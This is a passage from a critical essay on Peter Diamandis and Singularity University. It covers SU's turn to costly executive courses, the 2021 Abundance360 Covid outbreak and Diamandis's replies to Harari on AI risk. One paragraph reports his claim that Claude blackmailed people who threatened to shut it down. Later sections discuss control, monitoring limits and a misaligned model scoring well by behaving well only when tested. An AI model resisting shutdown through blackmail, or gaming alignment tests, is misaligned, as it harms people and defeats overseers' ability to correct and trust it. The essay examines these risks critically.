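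Running SU as a business partly addresses this problem, and in his reply Nail lists "building a sustainable organization" among its highest priorities, alongside its mission. He has a point, because a school that lives on donations can lose its main programme when a donor changes its mind. But the customers who can sustain such a business are mostly executives, and they don't want to pay for students from 30 countries to take a free summer course.

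### Job cuts and executive courses

In November 2019, 21 months after the investment, Anderson told the faculty by email that Nail was leaving and that SU would cut staff. A person familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that SU would cut about 60 jobs, more than a third of the total if it still employed about 170 people. Many employees heard the news while attending an SU summit in Athens. Anderson wrote that SU would try to sign up more individual and corporate members, and Diamandis and Kurzweil said in a message that they were more dedicated to SU than ever.

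SU had bought Futurism, a technology news site, earlier that year. It sold the site in 2021 to Recurrent Ventures, a media company.

By 2019, the free places that Google paid for had ended, and the GSP had returned as the Global Startup Program. It charged $30,000 for two three-week sessions and a year of online networking, or $5,000 for each week in person. Students in 2009 had paid $25,000 for nine weeks, or about $2,800 a week. General inflation over those ten years was only about a fifth, so the course had become considerably more expensive per week.

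SU now sells mainly to senior managers. SU's *The Singularity Executive Program* advertises a five-day course in Silicon Valley for $15,900, with 120 places, and the next one is in May 2027. SU offers one full scholarship for each course. If the other 119 people paid the full price, SU would take in about $1.9 million in a week, more than Google used to give the GSP in a year.

Abundance360, whose 2021 summit led to a Covid outbreak, is also part of SU now. Its *Abundance Application* lists memberships for 2026–27 at $12,500, $27,500 and $55,000 a year and puts the number of members at more than 600. Even if all of them paid the lowest fee, the total would be at least $7.5 million a year. The most expensive tier has a waiting list and includes "direct access to Peter for his insights." According to the page, "all prices are subject to increase based on demand." This is a strong example of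 what Danaylov criticizes, although the scarcity of Diamandis's time is real rather than invented.

SU's record on prices is better than Danaylov predicted. Its week-long executive course cost $14,500 in 2019, and the price has risen by about 10 percent since then, less than general inflation. If the price had halved every two years, as exponential technologies are supposed to do, a place in May 2027 would cost about $1,100. Danaylov also guessed that SU's owners were preparing to sell it, most likely to Google, but that hasn't happened.

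SU has also partly met Danaylov's main demand. In August 2025 it launched online courses with prices starting at $449 (Singularity University, 2025). The first was a 15-hour introduction to exponential thinking, taught by Diamandis. The starting price is a small fraction of the executive course's, and people can take the courses from anywhere. But they launched ten years after Danaylov's talk and, unlike Khan Academy's courses, they aren't free.

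Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* describes the company as "executive education for leaders" and says that its mission has not changed since it began. It lists three programmes: the executive course, custom courses for organizations and a three-day course on biotechnology. It does not mention the goal of helping a billion people. The company now judges its success by customer satisfaction, reporting more than 15,000 alumni, 92 percent of whom recommend it.

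Nail has returned as one of the experts on the executive course, where he teaches a session on AI and jobs. Another session in the course is meant to explain why "advanced technologies by themselves don't deliver returns"; the reasons given are workforce models and the way institutions are run. Ogden made much the same complaint about *Abundance* in 2012.

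## Objections about catastrophic risk: the 2021 Covid outbreak and AI

Diamandis's charts record what has already happened, so they can't show how likely a disaster is that has never happened before. People who learn to see worry as a quirk of the brain may also ignore a real threat.

A good safety record can be weak evidence that a technology is safe. If a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through thirty years without one is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is 97 percent. Thirty good years are likely in both cases, so they hardly help us tell which risk we face, and a new technology has an even shorter record. But over a century, the higher risk adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe and the lower one to about 10 percent.

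By 2021 Covid had undone about a quarter of the world's gain in life expectancy since 2000, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier trend alone. An optimist can answer that the world soon recovered most of the loss, and that people have been wrongly predicting ruin for centuries. That answer works for disasters people can recover from, but not for human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to recover.

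The people who build a technology can misjudge it too. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that understanding the world more deeply gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. If so, exponential technology should increase both kinds of power, but Diamandis's charts mostly track the power to improve the world.

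Nielsen's argument is general, and critics of AI optimism seldom single out Diamandis. The closest thing to a direct confrontation is *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible. Keating, a physicist, asked Diamandis about Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, which argues that Silicon Valley's techno-utopia will lead to dystopia. Keating listed Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel as its targets, but not Diamandis.

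Diamandis replied "what a loser" and pointed to the hundred or so charts at the back of *We Are as Gods*. Those charts are good evidence that technology has helped people, but Becker, as Keating described him, was making a claim about the future.

Keating's own objections were mostly about whether AI can have judgment rather than whether it is dangerous, but they led Diamandis to explain how he expects AI to become wise. It would simulate a hundred billion scenarios and choose the one with the best outcome, much as SpaceX improves its Starship rocket with data from each flight. SpaceX can lose a rocket and launch another, though. A simulation of something that has never happened depends on its designers' assumptions, which can be wrong, as they were for the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

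Diamandis has long known about the objection. *Abundance* has a roughly 12-page appendix, "Dangers of the Exponentials," which begins with Bill Joy's *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies could make humans an endangered species. The appendix covers "gray goo" (runaway nanomachines that consume the world), home-made bioweapons, hackers, and the loss of jobs to robots and AI.

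### The Abundance360 outbreak

In mid-March 2020, as the San Francisco Bay Area issued the first stay-at-home order in the United States, Diamandis tweeted about "the viral spread of fear" and the harm it was doing to the economy, and wrote that "the level of panic is doing as much damage." Diamandis, who has a medical degree from Harvard, also responded to the virus itself. Within two weeks the XPRIZE Foundation had offered $7.5 million in prizes for fighting it, and he later co-founded a vaccine company, Covaxx.

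Ten months later Diamandis hosted the A360 summit in person. Eileen Guo's investigation, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2021 and reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram*, quotes an email that SU's head of content, James Del, sent him on November 30, 2020. Del wrote that inviting SU's community to a locked-down city looked like "a PR crisis waiting to happen," and he suggested promoting only the online version. The warning, as Guo quotes it, was more about appearances than infection. Days later California banned private gatherings of any size and hotel stays for nonessential travel.

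Diamandis went ahead with A360. He told Guo that he had committed to running it for 25 years and that it had always been in person. About 30 members, who each paid $30,000 a year, met mostly unmasked in the XPRIZE office near Los Angeles from January 24 to 26, 2021. Intensive-care units in the area were full at the time.

The first positive result came on January 28. The organizers told speakers and members that day and asked them to get another test. But on January 29 A360's executive director, Will Weisman, told employees that there would be "no further emails to attendees or vendors," and Diamandis asked them to keep all Covid information in one group chat. California law required employers to report clusters of cases to the local health agency. Diamandis admitted that nobody had done so, and suggested this was because he and half his staff had been sick in bed.

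Diamandis apologized in a blog post on February 12, two days after county health officials visited the office and about an hour before Guo was due to interview him. AP (2021) quotes the post's admission, "I was wrong." The post called the summit a "virtual studio-broadcast production" with a live audience, although A360 had no filming permit and the city was not issuing any for indoor filming. It did not acknowledge the ban on gatherings. Guo asked Diamandis whether he had known he was breaking the rules, and Diamandis said he wasn't sure he wanted to answer on the record.

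After the summit, Diamandis invited attendees to a webinar. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward*, an anesthesiologist named Matt Cook recommended inhaling amniotic fluid and colloidal silver, and attendees received order forms. The US Food and Drug Administration classed seven of the recommended treatments as fraudulent. Cook was also one of the medical advisers Diamandis consulted before deciding to hold the summit. The Daily Beast's *Biotech Executive Apologizes for Superspreader Conference by Promoting His Unapproved Products* reports that Diamandis used the webinar to promote one of his own companies. This is harder to excuse than the summit, because by then he knew that people were ill.

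### What the case numbers show

Diamandis gave these figures for the 84 people present:

| Group | People | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Faculty | about 9 | 4 | about 44% |
| Staff | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Masked production crew | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 84 | 21 | 25% |

Diamandis's post put the total at 24. When Guo asked about the difference, he said two support staff might also have tested positive, which would still leave one case unexplained. "Someone is tracking," he said, but he didn't know who. Guo had counted 32 cases, and he told her this was probably too low if it included family members.

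Diamandis was "flabbergasted" to learn how unreliable the tests could be. Everyone had needed four negative results: one within 72 hours before the summit, one on arrival and one on each following morning. If each test missed one infection in five, and the misses were independent, all four would miss an infected person only one time in 625.

But the misses were not independent, because the virus takes several days to reach a level that tests can detect. Suppose this takes more than three days and a member catches Covid at an airport on January 23. The test before the trip is negative because he isn't infected yet, and the tests on the 24th, 25th and 26th are negative because it is too early to detect the virus. By the afternoon of the 26th he may be contagious, in a room full of people who feel safe without masks because everyone has tested negative four times. A quarantine before the summit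 would have caught many such cases, but the organizers didn't ask for one.

Gans says in *There is no such thing as no risk*, an economist's newsletter on Covid, that the conference "tried very hard to be Covid-safe but failed." That seems generous, because the organizers worked hard on testing, which let them hold the event, but put much less effort into precautions that would have made it unpleasant or impossible.

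According to AP, Diamandis concluded that masks and distancing work, and his numbers fit that conclusion. If the crew had faced the same 43 percent risk as everyone else, the chance of no cases among 35 people would have been practically zero. But the crew also stayed apart from the other groups, so the table can't separate the effect of masks from that of distance. And if the two support staff who may have tested positive belonged to the crew, the count of zero crew cases is wrong.

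The outbreak is relevant to Diamandis's judgment, though not to how dangerous AI is. He took a run of good results as evidence of safety, when the results would have looked much the same without it.

### Three answers to Harari

Fear of AI grew sharply in September 2026, and much of it came from inside the industry. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Coxon and Hubinger may be wrong, but it is hard to attribute their views to frightening headlines, because the headlines were about their own work.

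On November 30, Diamandis published his fullest answer to such fears, after watching the historian Yuval Noah Harari debate Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In it, he disputes three of Harari's ideas.

Harari says that AI companies are trying to create gods and keep them as slaves, and that real gods would not stay slaves. Diamandis calls this a false choice because a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support humanity. He borrows the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's analogy of a mother who is far more intelligent than her infant but wants only the best for the child. The analogy shows that such a relationship is possible, but not that AI companies know how to produce it. Evolution gave mothers strong instincts to care for their children, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. The infant also doesn't control the mother, which supports much of Harari's argument.

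Diamandis's own evidence makes the problem look harder. In the debate with Keating, he said that in 96 percent of cases Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had blackmailed people who threatened to shut it down, and that Anthropic had traced this to dystopian stories in its training data. He is helping to run a film competition, the Future Vision XPRIZE, partly to give AI models more hopeful stories to learn from. If he is right about the cause, better stories might help, but a leading company would also have unintentionally taught its model to blackmail people.

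Harari also suggests that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis replies that an AI that wants more energy and computing power has a strong reason to help build fusion reactors and solar plants in space, which would also make food, water and healthcare cheaper for people. But an AI with a reason to produce more energy may have no reason to share it. For example, if people now use all 100 units of energy that the world produces, and AI raises production to 1,000 units but its data centers take 950, people are left with 50. Diamandis says humans must write the AI's objectives, so his answer works only if AI can be aligned with those objectives.

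While speculating with Keating about life in the universe, Diamandis called humanity "simply a transient boot disk for intelligence" and said that humans would disappear and AI would persist. He was talking about the very long run, but it's an odd remark from someone who promises that humans and AI can prosper together.

Harari's third argument is that humans are unlikely to keep control of something far more intelligent than they are. Diamandis answers "Maybe," and says that control alone was never the goal and that alignment must come first. An aligned superintelligence might not need to be controlled, but control also lets people correct mistakes in alignment. If Harari is right, the companies would have to get alignment right before they lost control, and they would need a reliable way to tell whether they had. Diamandis himself says no agreed, independent test exists.

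### What he asks of the AI companies

Diamandis's first proposal is a published objective for AI, which is in effect the abundance thesis: food, water, energy, healthcare and education for everyone. Publishing it would let outsiders judge a company against its promise, but it wouldn't make the AI adopt the goal. The wording also matters a great deal if a very capable system is going to pursue it. A well-run prison could supply everything on this list, which leaves out the freedom Diamandis had included when he spoke to Keating in June.

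He also wants companies to "pace the frontier," which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. This is a change from *Abundance*, which concluded that putting the brakes on technology wouldn't work. He supports a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that all companies track log-perplexity and agree not to pass common limits until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower number means a better predictor. If perplexity falls from 8 to 4, log-perplexity falls from about 2.1 to 1.4.

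A shared metric would make it harder for a company to advance quickly unnoticed. But Pachocki's metric, log-perplexity, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies add many skills later through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Diamandis had reported in August that Altman paused reinforcement learning at OpenAI because the models' capabilities were outpacing the company's safety systems. A limit on log-perplexity alone could fail to prevent capabilities from outpacing safety in this later stage.

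He also likes Musk's idea that rival companies should test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find flaws, though they may also exaggerate them to delay a competitor. Testing before release would not cover the time when a company is already using a new model internally.

Diamandis also wants every leading AI company to publish quarterly the share of its computing power that it uses for alignment research. He cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent. Regular figures would make it possible to check such pledges, but a company could meet a 20 percent target with research that produces nothing useful.

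So he also asks for a measure of results. Independent evaluators would calculate and publish a single alignment score for each leading model. He lists what exists so far. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, a benchmark called MASK measures honesty, and Anthropic's Petri tool runs automated audits. In the summer 2026 index, Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while xAI and DeepSeek got an F. He wants companies to compete as fiercely on alignment as they do on coding.

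The idea is in keeping with Diamandis's founding of the XPRIZE, and competition would probably attract money and talent. The danger is that companies would train their models to do well on the test. When a coding score is misleading, users soon find out because the program doesn't work. But a misaligned model that behaved well during tests could get an excellent score, and users might not find out until it did something terrible. Secret and frequently changing tests would reduce this risk, but people would still trust a single famous score more than they should.

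### From "spread of fear" to "pandemic of fear"

In August 2026, Diamandis wrote that "nobody cares about alignment." Three months later, he called for putting alignment ahead of everything else. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because he made the first while explaining why Americans oppose data centers. The public may care mostly about wages while the companies still have a duty to make AI safe.

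His advice did change, however. In August he told the industry to win back trust with cheaper healthcare and housing, "not safety pledges" or "alignment research papers." In November he asked for safety commitments and published measurements. He had already made part of the case for this in the August essay, where he complained that outsiders can't inspect closed models and compared companies that say "trust us" to the tobacco industry.

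Diamandis still argues, as he did in March 2020, that fear is itself a contagion. In the November essay, he calls on AI leaders to "quell the pandemic of fear." He cites the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten, whose work shows that stress chemicals weaken the part of the brain that plans and solves complex problems. He also compares society to a motorcyclist, who steers toward whatever he stares at.

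Panic makes people think badly, and this is a fair warning to anyone who can't sleep because of AI. But a researcher who estimates a 10 percent chance of extinction may be calm, and people have to notice a danger before they can avoid it.

In his 2020 tweets, Diamandis treated fear as a harm comparable to the virus, when the virus had barely begun to spread in the United States. In 2026 he still wants people to be less afraid, but he concedes that humans may lose control of AI. He asks companies to slow down and let rivals check their work, precautions that people who fear AI might also ask for.
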